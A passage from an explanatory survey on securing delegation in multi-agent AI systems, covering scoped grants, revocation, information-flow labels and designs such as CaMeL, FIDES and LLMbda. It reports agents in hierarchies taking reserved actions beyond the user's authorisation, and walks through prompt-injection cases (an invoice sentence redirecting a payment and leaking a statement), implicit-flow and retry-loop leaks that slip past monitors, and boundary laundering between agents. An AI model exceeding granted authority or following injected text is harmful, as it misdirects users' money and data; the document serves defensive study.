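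On average across five models, single agents took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, peer networks in 0.7% and hierarchies in 11.7%. Hierarchies also completed more tasks than peer networks, 97.1% against 86.1%. Going from one level of supervisors to three raised completion by 4.6 percentage points and the rate of reserved actions from 2.7% to 19.8%. The deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, so depth alone may not account for the rise.

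More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restates the user's request. Whether a loss did harm depended on which model received the work. All-Sol teams (GPT-5.6 Sol) lost the restriction in 44.7% of runs, according to a language model that judged the transcripts, but Sol hierarchies took reserved actions in only 1.0% of tasks. The rate rose to 24.9% when Sol led workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, compared with an average of about 9% for all-Nano hierarchies. A company that tested the two models separately would have underestimated the risk of combining them.

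Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. Both start with a policy that has one rule per tool. Each rule states the tool's permitted scope and whether the user has authorised it now, reserved it for later approval or ruled it out. One defence stores the policy outside the team and checks every call against it. The other attaches the policy to the work, and each handoff may narrow the policy.

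| | Original policy checked on every call | Policy narrowed at each handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved actions | Reduced for every model configuration | None executed |
| Required calls blocked | At most 3.5% | Up to 54.5% |
| Change in completed tasks | At most 4.5 points | A loss of up to 36.3 points |

The narrowing defence blocked so much because a model determined how far to narrow the policy. The model was given the subtask and the next agent's role but not the user's request, and it removed permissions that later steps needed. Ordinary code prevented it from widening the policy but did not limit how much it could remove.

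This is good evidence against letting a model guess the terms of a delegated grant, but weaker evidence against attenuation, because the main purpose of extra narrowing is to contain a compromised agent and the benchmark didn't include one. For Ana, a sensible design would check each payment against her original grant and use fixed rules to narrow authority further. For example, the payment agent would never receive permission to read statements.

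The small loss of completed work from checking the original policy should also be read with some caution. A model wrote that policy from the user's request, and another model often judged whether a call fell within the policy's scope. The tests had no live user, so the software approved the call whenever the monitor requested confirmation. A real user who refused some of those requests, or took an hour to answer, would see less work completed.

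Checking against the original also requires a monitor that can see every call. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) studies systems in which agents run by different operators pass work along with no central controller. A single malicious agent could cause up to 100% of tasks to fail. The paper points out that scoped authority restricts what an agent may do but does not show that it did its job faithfully, and adds signed records of each step so that an auditor can later identify the agent responsible.

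### What frameworks and protocols provide

Current products often create new agents without narrowing the authority they inherit. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined three coding agents, Codex, OpenCode and Gemini CLI, in 13 configurations. (One researcher has a company affiliation.) They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and worked out which participants could cause each one. Child agents in Codex and OpenCode held as much authority as their parents. Gemini CLI's general-purpose helper did too, while its investigator agent held much less.

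Chen and colleagues also found that restricting a tool may not prevent the outcome. OpenCode's planning mode bars the main agent from ordinary file editing but still lets it use the command line. All 537 outcomes that were possible in normal mode remained possible in planning mode, and a single participant could still bring about each of them.

*Delegation Without Trust* checks frameworks and standards against eight requirements, including narrowing authority at each hop, a traceable chain back to a person, revocation, and enforcement outside the model. Its authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product that they say meets all eight, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent in place of a model, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents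 to tools. They report that none of the three frameworks meets any of the requirements by default. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, and developers can add controls themselves.

MCP does better because it builds on OAuth. Each token must name the server it is for, so the payment server rejects a token for Ana's calendar. Tokens are short-lived, and the server validates them without involving the agent's model. MCP has no rule for narrowing authority from one agent to the next. The paper rates MCP's support for revocation as partial in one table and absent in another.

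Deployment may be a bigger problem than the specification. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a study of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that over 40% offered tools without authentication. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

OAuth's Token Exchange extension supports delegation. The orchestrator presents its token to an authorisation server and receives another for the next service, with a nested record of who is acting for whom. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't require infrastructure to compute a narrower scope at each hop. Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can express structured terms such as Ana's account and limit. A company could combine the two extensions and add its own rule for narrowing scope.

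*Delegation Without Trust* reviews nine standards and reaches a similar conclusion. Macaroons can narrow authority, and other standards can tie a token to the agent that received it or make it expire quickly. But according to the paper, no standard profile yet combines these features at every hop with a check outside the model. The paper doesn't assess A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, so its conclusion rests on general identity standards and MCP.

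### Forbidden combinations and limits on damage

Even a narrow grant may permit two actions that are harmless separately and harmful together. An agent that may read Ana's statements and may also send email can send her statements to a stranger. Muruaga, an independent researcher, adds a list of forbidden combinations to each grant. A scope has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted types of action A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations X. Delegation combines the delegator's scope with the limits of the recipient's role:

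(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Only shared permissions remain, and all prohibitions apply. The monitor records which types of action the session has already used. If X contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company", the monitor refuses either action once the session has used the other. Checking for longer ordered sequences catches an agent that reads a secret, writes it to a file and later sends the file.

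Muruaga also limits damage numerically. Each resource has a damage score between 0 and 1, and an agent can reach a permitted resource only if

damage score ≤ ceiling − damage budget already used

Suppose account 17 has a score of 0.3, the payroll account has a score of 0.8, and the orchestrator's ceiling is 0.5. The orchestrator can use account 17 but not payroll. After one payment it has 0.2 left, so neither it nor any agent below it can pay from account 17 again. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows from one hop to the next, though it may stay the same size. The proof assumes that scopes only narrow, scores stay consistent, and any damage budget a parent has already used counts against its child's budget. The theorem covers only a single chain, so agents working in parallel still need a shared budget.

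By a second theorem, no sequence of permitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome. The theorem assumes that, for each forbidden outcome, X covers at least one pair of the actions needed to produce it, that the monitor considers requests one at a time, and that the effective list stays fixed during the session. The conclusion follows almost immediately from those assumptions. In practice, whoever writes the list can use the theorem to work out what it must cover. Nobody has yet checked the two proofs by machine.

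Muruaga tested the monitor on InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 attack cases, 544 of which try to steal data. With that list complete, the monitor blocked all 544. After Muruaga removed one pair from the list, 39.9% of those attacks succeeded. In the other 510 cases, a single action does the harm, and 60.4% of these succeeded even with the complete list because each action was within the agent's scope.

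AgentDojo, another public benchmark, places agents in simulated settings such as a bank and an office. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, so the test of the monitor didn't depend on whether a model follows the injected instructions. Across 609 combinations of task and attack, data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting. Destructive attacks fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation, such as creating false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

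With this protection, the agent completed 13.9 percentage points fewer of its users' tasks in 949 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, or 8.6 points fewer when a simulated person could approve actions the monitor had held. Progent, a rival system with hand-written policies, also stopped every attack in Muruaga's two runs of it, in the settings he could compare, with similar task completion.

A rule against reading an outside document and then sending money would stop the injected sentence from misdirecting Ana's payment, but it would also stop every invoice payment. Muruaga lets the session's declared purpose lift such a rule in advance. Once Ana's purpose lifts it, the rule no longer protects her, and catching a wrong payee requires checking the details of the payment call, which Muruaga leaves to other mechanisms. The monitor also discards its record of past actions when a session ends, so an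 agent can read a secret in one session and send it in the next.

### Purpose-bound capabilities

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) encodes more of the task in the capability. Each grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the labels of data the holder may move, the permitted operations and destinations (which the paper calls sinks), and how many more times the holder may delegate. It also records whether it has been revoked.

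In one example, a user wants a summary of a confidential contract. The orchestrator may read, transform and send text, and may delegate. It gives a formatting agent a grant to transform the text and send it only to the user. A sentence hidden in the contract tells the formatter to send the restrictive clauses to an outside address. The monitor blocks the transfer because that address isn't among the formatter's permitted destinations. If the orchestrator tries to add the address to the formatter's grant, the monitor blocks that too, because the orchestrator isn't permitted to send to that address either.

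An agent states the purpose of each action, and the monitor compares that text with the purpose written in the grant. This check can't establish the agent's actual intent. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tested agents that declared misleading purposes, the agents gained nothing, because the limits on data and destinations still applied.

When given injected instructions, two small open models proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 cases. The monitor blocked every one, as it had to, because each case named something outside the grant. The researchers therefore treat their perfect scores on scripted cases and on 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron as checks that the software follows its specification.

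The root grant, A₀, is more likely to cause problems. Trusted software, which Tran-Truong and colleagues call the adapter, creates it from the user's task. When they added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor worked correctly, because attenuation preserved the mistake along with the rest of the grant.

### Revoking a grant after copies have spread

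Suppose Ana cancels the payment at noon, but the payment agent has already passed the job to a helper scheduled to run at three. An instruction telling the payment agent to stop may not reach the helper. Even if it does, the helper could still make the payment if its model doesn't follow the instruction.

DelegateGuard revokes a grant and every grant that descends from it. When the helper presents its identifier at three, the monitor follows the chain upwards through the payment agent and the orchestrator, finds a revoked grant and refuses the request. Copying the identifier doesn't get around this, because every copy points to the same entry in the monitor's table. Revoking only the helper's grant, however, leaves the payment agent free to act or to appoint another helper, so Ana's contract should specify which grant a cancellation removes.

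Signed tokens are harder to withdraw. The payment service can verify one without contacting whoever issued it, so a copy that expires at midnight could still work twelve hours after Ana cancels. The service could check a list of revoked tokens on every call, but the list must then be current and reachable. Alternatively, the issuer could make tokens last five minutes and refuse to renew them after a cancellation. That cuts the delay to five minutes at most, but it requires constant renewals and halts legitimate work if the issuer goes offline.

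*Delegation Without Trust* states that Token Exchange provides no revocation of its own. The paper's broker invalidates a token along with the tokens derived from it, and in the paper's own tests it refused a child of a revoked token. DelegateGuard's prototype can revoke grants but gives them no expiry time, so a forgotten grant stays valid. A contract should require both revocation and expiry.

Neither mechanism cancels authority that the agent has already converted into another form. If the payment agent used Ana's grant before noon to schedule a transfer at the bank, the bank will carry it out without a check by her monitor. A password or access token that the agent obtained from another service will also work without that check. The contract must list what a grant can be exchanged for and who cancels each item. It must also prevent a restored backup from reinstating the grant.

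### A destination that is both authorised and visible

Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with four alternatives. They wrote 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the authority the agents already had, and measured each system's effect on five legitimate tasks. In five further cases, a worker tried to act after its parent task had been cancelled.

| Treatment | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 |
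|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| List of allowed destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Label-based flow rules | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Monitor that searches outgoing content for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On leaks alone, DelegateGuard did no better than a simple list of permitted destinations. It handled cancelled tasks better, and it blocked five more cases that the list allowed, in which an agent sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The content monitor stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because it couldn't distinguish proper disclosures from improper ones.

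All three of DelegateGuard's leaks came from a code-review task in which the agent had to post comments that outsiders could read and had access to details of an undisclosed vulnerability. In a longer test with live conversations, leaks fell from 38 of 45 attacked runs to 9, all in code review.

Their Proposition 1 explains why. It applies to any monitor that decides by holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of delegation, but ignores what and how much a message contains. If a destination is both authorised and visible from outside, such a monitor will permit an agent to send a secret there in at least one run. The proof compares a harmless message with one that contains the secret but matches it in everything the monitor examines. Because the monitor permits the harmless message, it must also permit the other.

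The argument holds only if both messages carry the same labels. In the 26 attacks, the untrusted agent declared its own labels, so it could leave off the secret one. Labels from a trusted source would prevent this, but they wouldn't resolve the code-review case, where the task itself required permission to post material with the vulnerability's label.

Ana's payment has such a destination in the bank transfer's reference field, which the supplier can read. A hijacked payment agent could write the balance of account 17 there even if the payee, account, amount, number of uses and expiry were all correct. To prevent this, Ana's contract needs a rule about what may enter that field and a label on her balance that the payment agent can't remove.

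## Rules for information flow

The payment agent may have a good reason to read the balance of account 17, such as checking that it covers the invoice. Access rules can permit or forbid the agent to read the balance, but they don't control where the balance goes afterwards, such as into a summary, a message or a reference field. Denning (1976) proposed rules for this in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*. Under these rules, a system attaches a label to each piece of data, computes a label for anything derived from it, and checks that label against the destination.

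### Lattices and joins

Denning sorts data into security classes and defines which flows between them are permissible. A ⊑ B means that information in class A may flow into class B. Information may always stay in its own class. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C, because a program could copy the information through B. If two classes may flow into each other, they are the same class. There is a lowest class, for public constants, and any two classes A and B have a join, A ⊔ B, which is the least restrictive class that both may flow into. A finite set of classes with these properties is a lattice.

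The join supplies the label for derived data. Suppose an agent summarises two documents, one readable by Ana, Ben and Cy and the other by Ana, Cy and Dee. The summary may contain anything from either, so only people who may read both may read it:

{Ana, Ben, Cy} ∩ {Ana, Cy, Dee} = {Ana, Cy}

A shorter list of readers is a more restrictive label, so the join of the sources' labels is the intersection of their reader lists. Ben may read one of the sources but not the summary, because the summary's label doesn't record which sentence came from which document.

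Microsoft's *Information-flow control* applies this arithmetic to an agent that answers Alex's email. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed him. After the agent reads both messages, its reply carries the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send the reply to Marco on its own. This prevents an accidental leak, even though nobody is attacking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the label would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could send the reply.

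Bell and LaPadula designed a confidentiality rule of this kind in 1973. A process with clearance P may read data of class A only if A ⊑ P, and may write to a place of class B only if P ⊑ B. It can therefore copy data from A to B only if A ⊑ P ⊑ B. A process with secret clearance can read a public notice but can't write one, because the notice might then contain a secret.

Biba's 1977 model applies the same idea to integrity, where the danger is that unreliable data will influence something that must be reliable. With two levels, the ordering is trusted ⊑ untrusted, so trusted data may go into an untrusted document but not the reverse. The join of the two levels is untrusted, so a summary that includes even one sentence from an untrusted source is untrusted as a whole.

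### Labels on Ana's payment

Ana's data needs both kinds of label.

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request and her $500 limit | Ana | Trusted |
| Invoice text, including the new bank details | Ana, supplier | Untrusted |
| The supplier's entry in the register | Ana, supplier | Trusted |
| Statement of account 17 | Ana | Trusted |
| Payment confirmation with the statement attached | Ana | Untrusted |

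Both halves of the injected sentence fail, and the monitor does not need to detect that it is an attack. The payment fails because the payment tool accepts only a trusted payee. The confirmation may not be sent to the supplier because it combines text that Ana and the supplier may read with a statement that only Ana may read.

Ana's contract needs an endorsement, a stated exception under which the monitor treats a payee as trusted if it matches the register. This is necessary even if the agent looks up the account number in the register, because the agent has to take the supplier's name from the invoice, and that name determines which entry it finds. The result is the join of an untrusted name and a trusted register, so it is untrusted.

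Labels also have to stay attached to values in storage. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent on Monday to keep the details of an invoice and on Tuesday to pay it. If the agent saves the account number without its label, by Tuesday the number looks like the agent's own knowledge. The paper's system stores the label with the value and restores both together.

### Labels with several owners

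A single list of readers works if everyone accepts whoever wrote it. *A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) presents labels for people who accept no common authority, and *Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) develops the idea. Each label is a set of policies, and each policy has an owner and a list of readers. Someone may read the data only if every policy permits it.

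In their example, Bob prepares his taxes with a program from a firm called Preparer, which keeps a proprietary database. Bob doesn't trust the firm with his income, and the firm doesn't trust Bob with its database. The program's working results depend on both:

{Bob: Bob} ⊔ {Preparer: Preparer} = {Bob: Bob; Preparer: Preparer}

Here the join is the union of the policies. Nobody can read the results, because Bob's policy excludes the firm and the firm's policy excludes Bob. To deliver the finished form, a small routine with Preparer's authority removes Preparer's policy, which leaves {Bob: Bob}. The routine can't change Bob's policy, so the firm never gains access to his income data.

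The general rule for such a release is that a process may change label L₁ to L₂ if

L₁ ⊑ L₂ ⊔ L_A

L_A contains one policy for each principal whose authority the process holds, and each of these policies lists no readers. They can replace policies that the process removes, but only those whose owner the process may act for. This is also why a label keeps a separate list of readers for each owner. A merged list would not show who imposed each restriction or who had the right to lift it.

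Agents in multi-agent systems often act for parties that have secrets to keep from each other. If Ana's agent negotiates a price with the supplier's agent, Ana wants to hide the most she would pay and the supplier wants to hide the least it would accept. The agreed price depends on both limits, and neither side would let the other's administrator decide what to reveal. With decentralised labels, each side writes the rules for its own data and approves any release of that data.

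The model needs a platform that both sides trust to apply the labels. Myers and Liskov point out that if the tax program ran on a computer under Bob's complete control, he could steal the database. Agents from different companies usually run on different companies' machines, so finding a platform both trust is harder than computing the labels. A contract between such agents has to state which platform handles data from both.

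Later schemes allow more complex consent rules. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) uses labels with two logical formulas, one for the principals whose consent a reader needs and one for the principals who created the data or vouch for it. Ana's company could require consent from "Ana and Ben" for one file and "Ana or Ben" for another. According to *First-Order Logic for Flow-Limited Authorization* (2020), a model from 2015 was the first to account directly for how the secrecy and integrity of data affect trust between principals. This matters when agents delegate to one another, because if an injected message could cause the system to record a false delegation from Ana, the attacker could release her data without breaking any rules.

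### Noninterference and hidden flows

Noninterference means that changing a protected input cannot change what an unauthorised observer sees. Suppose Ana's system runs twice, with different balances for account 17 and everything else the same. If the supplier sees the same thing both times, the balance hasn't interfered. The integrity version of this test changes the sentence injected into the invoice and checks whether the payee stays the same.

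*Secrecy in Multiagent Systems* (Halpern and O'Neill, 2008) traces the idea to Goguen and Meseguer in 1982 and compares it with nondeducibility, Sutherland's 1986 definition, which requires that an observer never be able to rule out any state of the secret. Halpern and O'Neill warn that definitions based only on what is possible can miss obvious leaks. Suppose an agent writes "Many thanks" in 90% of runs if Ana is rich and in 10% if she isn't. A supplier who reads those words can't rule out either case but has learned a good deal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a definition for agents has to compare probabilities.

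Information can also leak without anyone copying it. Denning calls a flow explicit if a program transfers data directly, as in an assignment, and implicit if the data determines whether an assignment happens. This two-line program has an implicit flow:

```
reference = "Thanks"
if balance > 10000: reference = "Many thanks"
```

Simple taint tracking copies labels along with data, so it can miss information revealed by a program's choice between two values. Suppose a program sets the reference in an outgoing message to one fixed public text if the balance exceeds 10,000 and to another if it does not. The reference keeps its public label because both texts are public, yet it reveals whether the balance exceeds 10,000. Searching the message for the balance would also miss the leak, because the balance itself does not appear there.

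One repair is to add the condition's label to anything the program assigns inside the branch. "Many thanks" would then carry the label of the balance, and the monitor would stop it. The repair still misses the branch the program doesn't take. Denning gives a short program by Fenton that exploits this, and a version for Ana's balance looks like this:

```
low = true; rich = true
if balance > 10000: low = false
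if low: rich = false
```

If the balance is high, `low` becomes false and secret. The last line then does nothing, so `rich` stays true and public. If the balance is low, the second line does nothing, `low` stays public, and the last line makes `rich` false and public. Either way, `rich` ends up public and correctly indicates whether the balance is high.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, report this flaw in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that tracks labels through programs written by a model. A checker can avoid the flaw by examining both branches before the program runs, and this check reveals nothing about the data. Girrens and Wang do this for agents. Before any tool runs, their planner writes a complete plan in a restricted language, and a verifier traces the plan's data and branches.

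Prompt injection is often an implicit flow as well. An injected sentence can lead a model to pay a registered supplier a second time, using an account number and amount from trusted records. The attacker caused the payment call, even though none of its arguments contain text the attacker wrote.

### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues first posted their LLMbda calculus in February 2026. It is a small programming language for agents, with formal rules for how labels move through both code and conversations. A conversation is a list of messages with one label for the whole list. It has four basic operations:

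- `send` adds a prompt to the conversation, whose label becomes the join of its old label and the prompt's.
- `recv` samples a reply from the model and runs it as code. Everything that code computes carries at least the conversation's label.
- `fork` carries out some steps on a copy of the conversation, then restores the original and keeps only the result.
- `clear` empties the conversation.

To read Ana's invoice, a program would fork the conversation, clear the copy, send it the invoice text and ask for the bank account. The answer comes back labeled untrusted. The main conversation never received the invoice, so the model that plans the payment is still working from trusted text. A payment tool can assert that its payee must be trusted, and the run stops if the payee isn't. The run also stops if the program tries to send a message to a public conversation inside a branch that depends on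 secret data, which blocks the conversational version of Fenton's trick.

The central theorem states a probabilistic form of noninterference, which compares how likely each outcome is. It is also termination-insensitive, meaning that a secret may affect whether the program finishes. A run that the monitor stops counts as unfinished.

Take two starting points that differ only in what the observer may not see. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities of the observer seeing outcome q from each. The theorem guarantees a single set of probabilities ω, adding up to at most 1, such that for every q

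μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q)

This amounts to taking the larger of the two probabilities for each outcome and requiring those larger values to add up to at most 1. With invented numbers for Ana's reference field:

| Supplier sees | Balance high | Balance low | Larger value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| "Many thanks" | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Total | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

One run in ten doesn't finish, and the difference between the columns is just small enough. If every run finished, each column would add up to 1 and the two would have to be identical. Garby and colleagues also prove a limit on the leak:

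½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ (d₀ + d₁) / 2

Here d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities of not finishing. Both sides equal 0.1 in the example. A system that often hangs or blocks can therefore leak more than one that rarely does.

The proof uses a second version of the language that skips any step as soon as its label becomes too secret for the observer, and returns an empty value instead. This version never computes with the secret, so its results can't depend on it. It produces each visible outcome at least as often as the real program does, so its probabilities can serve as ω for both starting points. The proof assistant Lean has checked the argument, which covers every program in the language, including code that the model writes during a run.

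The guarantee assumes that each reply follows a fixed probability distribution that depends only on the conversation. If a model provider kept a memory across conversations, `clear` wouldn't erase it. The calculus also treats tools and data sources as part of the program, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation, so developers must label the sources correctly and put checks on the sensitive tools. If someone mistakenly marks the invoice as trusted, the theorem still holds, but Ana's money goes to the thief.

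Garby and colleagues criticise two systems with weaker guarantees. For confidentiality, FIDES, from Microsoft researchers, guarantees only explicit secrecy, which covers direct copying but ignores leaks through branches. The two-line program would satisfy that standard. Garby and colleagues call the choice defensible but object that an auditor can't tell an intended exception from a real leak. They add that explicit secrecy is weakest where data and instructions are interchangeable, as they are in most agents.

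Besides the untaken branch, they criticize CaMeL for running its retry loop outside the label tracking. A blocked attempt can reveal one bit about a secret, and the loop then starts again with clean labels, so twenty attempts would be enough to find a whole number below a million. LLMbda also lets a bit escape when a run stops, but its retries happen inside the tracked program. Wrapping an LLMbda program in an ordinary retry loop would bring the problem back.

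### Why labels spread

Under these rules, labels can only become more restrictive. An agent that has read the two documents described earlier can write to Ana and Cy. If it then reads a third document meant for Ana and Dee, it can write only to Ana, even about matters that Cy already knows. If it reads a single web page, its whole context becomes untrusted and it can't make payments for the rest of the session. *APPA* treats this restriction as a property to preserve, because labels that could relax by themselves would offer no protection.

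Language models make label spreading worse. In an ordinary program, you can trace which inputs went into which output, but a model reads everything in its context as one stream, so a cautious system has to label each reply with the join of all the labels in its context. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists deciding which parts of a context to label separately as an open challenge. It suggests soft labels that estimate how much information an output carries about each source. These would be less restrictive, but a monitor would have to rely on estimates.

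Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, varied the structure of agent systems and measured how much useful work the labels prevented. This loss depended substantially on the size of the system and the allocation of tools, and some structural features correlated with it at up to 0.96. These results support having a separate agent read outside documents, as Ana does, but the study found that no design could remove the loss completely.

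Flow control can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On AgentDojo, the agent built by Girrens and Wang succeeded in 53.0% of runs with flow control off and 29.0% with it on. On their own version of the benchmark, which has several linked requests, the two rates were 62.5% and 35.3%. The main cause of the drop was the integrity check, which rejected plans that passed outside data to a sensitive action, such as a plan to pay an invoice.

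### Declassification and endorsement

Declassification lets some secret data out, and endorsement lets some untrusted data influence a protected action. Even Ana's simple payment needs both. The bank will pay $480 only if account 17 holds enough money, so a successful payment reveals something about her balance to the supplier. Strict noninterference would forbid the payment because of that leak alone.

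*Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, sorts exceptions by what information they release, who may release it, and where and when it may be released. The same criteria can be applied to endorsement.

| | Endorsing the payee | Declassifying one fact about the balance |
|---|---|---|
| What | A bank account that matches the register | Whether the account covers this payment |
| Who | Ana, in the contract | Ana, in the contract |
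| Where | The payee field of the payment tool | The result of the transfer |
| When | Once, before midnight | When the bank accepts or refuses the payment |

The "what" of an endorsement can be measured in bits. Garby and colleagues calculate that if an endorsement maps untrusted text to one of n fixed values, the attacker controls at most log₂ n bits. With 64 suppliers in the register, an attacker could use a hostile invoice to control 6 bits of the payee field, which is enough to pick the wrong registered supplier but not to specify a new bank account. The limit on the amount field is looser, since any number of cents up to $500 gives about 50,000 choices, or nearly 16 bits.

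Under the decentralised label model, only a policy's owner, or a process with the owner's authority, may relax the policy. Endorsement follows the same rule. Myers and Liskov treat an integrity label as an owner's guarantee about who has affected the data, so adding a guarantee requires that owner's authority. They also note that faulty code can damage integrity without reading anything untrusted. For example, a model could copy $48.00 as $480, so Ana might require a check of the amount even on a trusted invoice.

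Agent systems differ in how much control they give a model over releasing data. *Agent libOS* ties each release to one sender, destination and message. A model can block a release or refer it to someone else, but never approve it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a model classifies messages to unfamiliar recipients as "safe" or "blocked", so its approval can release data. That makes the model part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which Ana's contract forbids.

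Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel uses robust declassification, the rule that untrusted data may not trigger a release. If the agent's context is untrusted and some members of the channel aren't on the message's list of readers, the agent has to ask its user before posting and show who would gain access. If the context is trusted, the policy allows the post without checking the readers. The policy therefore stops an injected instruction from causing a leak, but it doesn't stop a leak caused by the agent's own mistake, like the one in Microsoft's email example that would have sent the sales figures to Marco.

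Garby and colleagues let the planning model write endorsements into its program, but only before it has seen any outside data. They prove that endorsement in LLMbda can't weaken the protection of secrets, whatever the attacker supplies. In tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, removing endorsement reduced completed runs from 36 to 30 out of 48 with the model Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. The statistical uncertainty is large, but the drop is plausible because several of the lost tasks required the agent to act on a file's contents.

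Endorsement also played a part in the only two attacks that succeeded, out of 1,296 attempts. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. If Ana tells her agent to pay whatever account the invoice gives, she has endorsed the bank details herself, and the labels can't show whether the account is the supplier's or a thief's.

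## Agent architectures that enforce flow rules

In an ordinary agent, the model that plans actions also reads documents, so its context becomes untrusted as soon as it opens Ana's invoice. Most designs that enforce flow rules avoid this by keeping the invoice's text away from the planning model. They build on the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, a privileged model plans the work and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and cannot use privileged tools.

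### Ana's invoice in three single-agent designs

To keep the comparison simple, suppose a single agent has tools to read the invoice, search the supplier register, make payments and send confirmations. Ana asks it to pay the invoice, which contains the thief's account number and the request to attach her statement.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, turns Ana's request into a program. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works. The planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes Python code from them. A simplified program for Ana could be:

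```
text = read_invoice()
bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", text)
pay(source=17, payee=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. The quarantined model reads the invoice, including the injected sentence, and may return the thief's account number, but it can't make payments or change the program. On the last line, the interpreter checks the payment tool's policy, which in Ana's case accepts a payee only if it comes from her or her register. This account number came from the invoice, so the interpreter refuses the payment.

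The request for the statement fails because the program has no step that reads the statement or sends a confirmation, and nothing in the invoice can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Only trusted information determines the program, and untrusted data can at most choose between its existing branches. Control-flow integrity wouldn't protect the payment, because the program already includes a step that pays someone, so CaMeL would send Ana's $480 to the thief unless the payment tool had a policy to prevent it.

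*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, which keeps the usual loop in which the planning model chooses one action at a time. FIDES attaches a label to the planner's context, which is everything the planner has read so far. If a tool returns data with a more restrictive label than the context, the runtime stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. After the agent opens the invoice, for example, the planner sees `#read_invoice_0` instead of the invoice's text.

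The planner can still work with the invoice. It calls a quarantined model to extract the account and the amount, receives the name of another variable that holds the result, and passes that name to the payment tool. The runtime looks up the value and checks two labels before it makes the call. The planner's decision to pay is labeled trusted because of its context, but the payee is labeled untrusted, so the runtime blocks the payment under a policy that requires a trusted payee.

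The planner may also open a variable and read it, but reading the invoice this way would rule out any later payment. FIDES can instead show the planner only a restricted answer, such as yes or no to "Is this invoice due today?" The label then records that the answer is untrusted and holds at most one bit. A policy can allow that much outside influence while rejecting free text, because a yes or no can't contain an injected instruction.

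SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang that stores labels with remembered values, blocks violations earlier than the other two systems. Its planner writes the entire plan before any tool runs and cannot retry if the plan fails. A plan can contain only six kinds of step: retrieving a stored result, calling a tool, consulting the quarantined model, showing something to the user, branching and looping. The deployer's settings specify that the invoice reader returns untrusted data and that the payment tool needs trusted inputs, so the verifier rejects the plan before the agent opens the invoice.

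SPA would reject an honest invoice for the same reason. The published system has no endorsement step, so Ana can't tell it to trust an account that matches her register. Her best option would be to name the supplier and the amount in her request, so that the agent wouldn't need to read the invoice. Those values would inherit the request's trusted label, the register would return a trusted account, and the verifier would accept the payment.

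On later days, SPA's planner receives a description of each stored result, including its format, its purpose and the request that produced it. The planner can use this description to identify yesterday's invoice as relevant without reading the invoice itself. The plan must then include an explicit step to retrieve the value.

### Untrusted text between agents

Ana's actual system has three agents, and giving each one CaMeL doesn't solve the problem. The orchestrator's program might ask the reader agent for a report and then call the payment agent with the instruction "Pay this bill:" followed by the report. The payment agent treats the whole instruction as coming from its user. Its planning model therefore reads the injected sentence, which the first two agents had kept away from their own planning models. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

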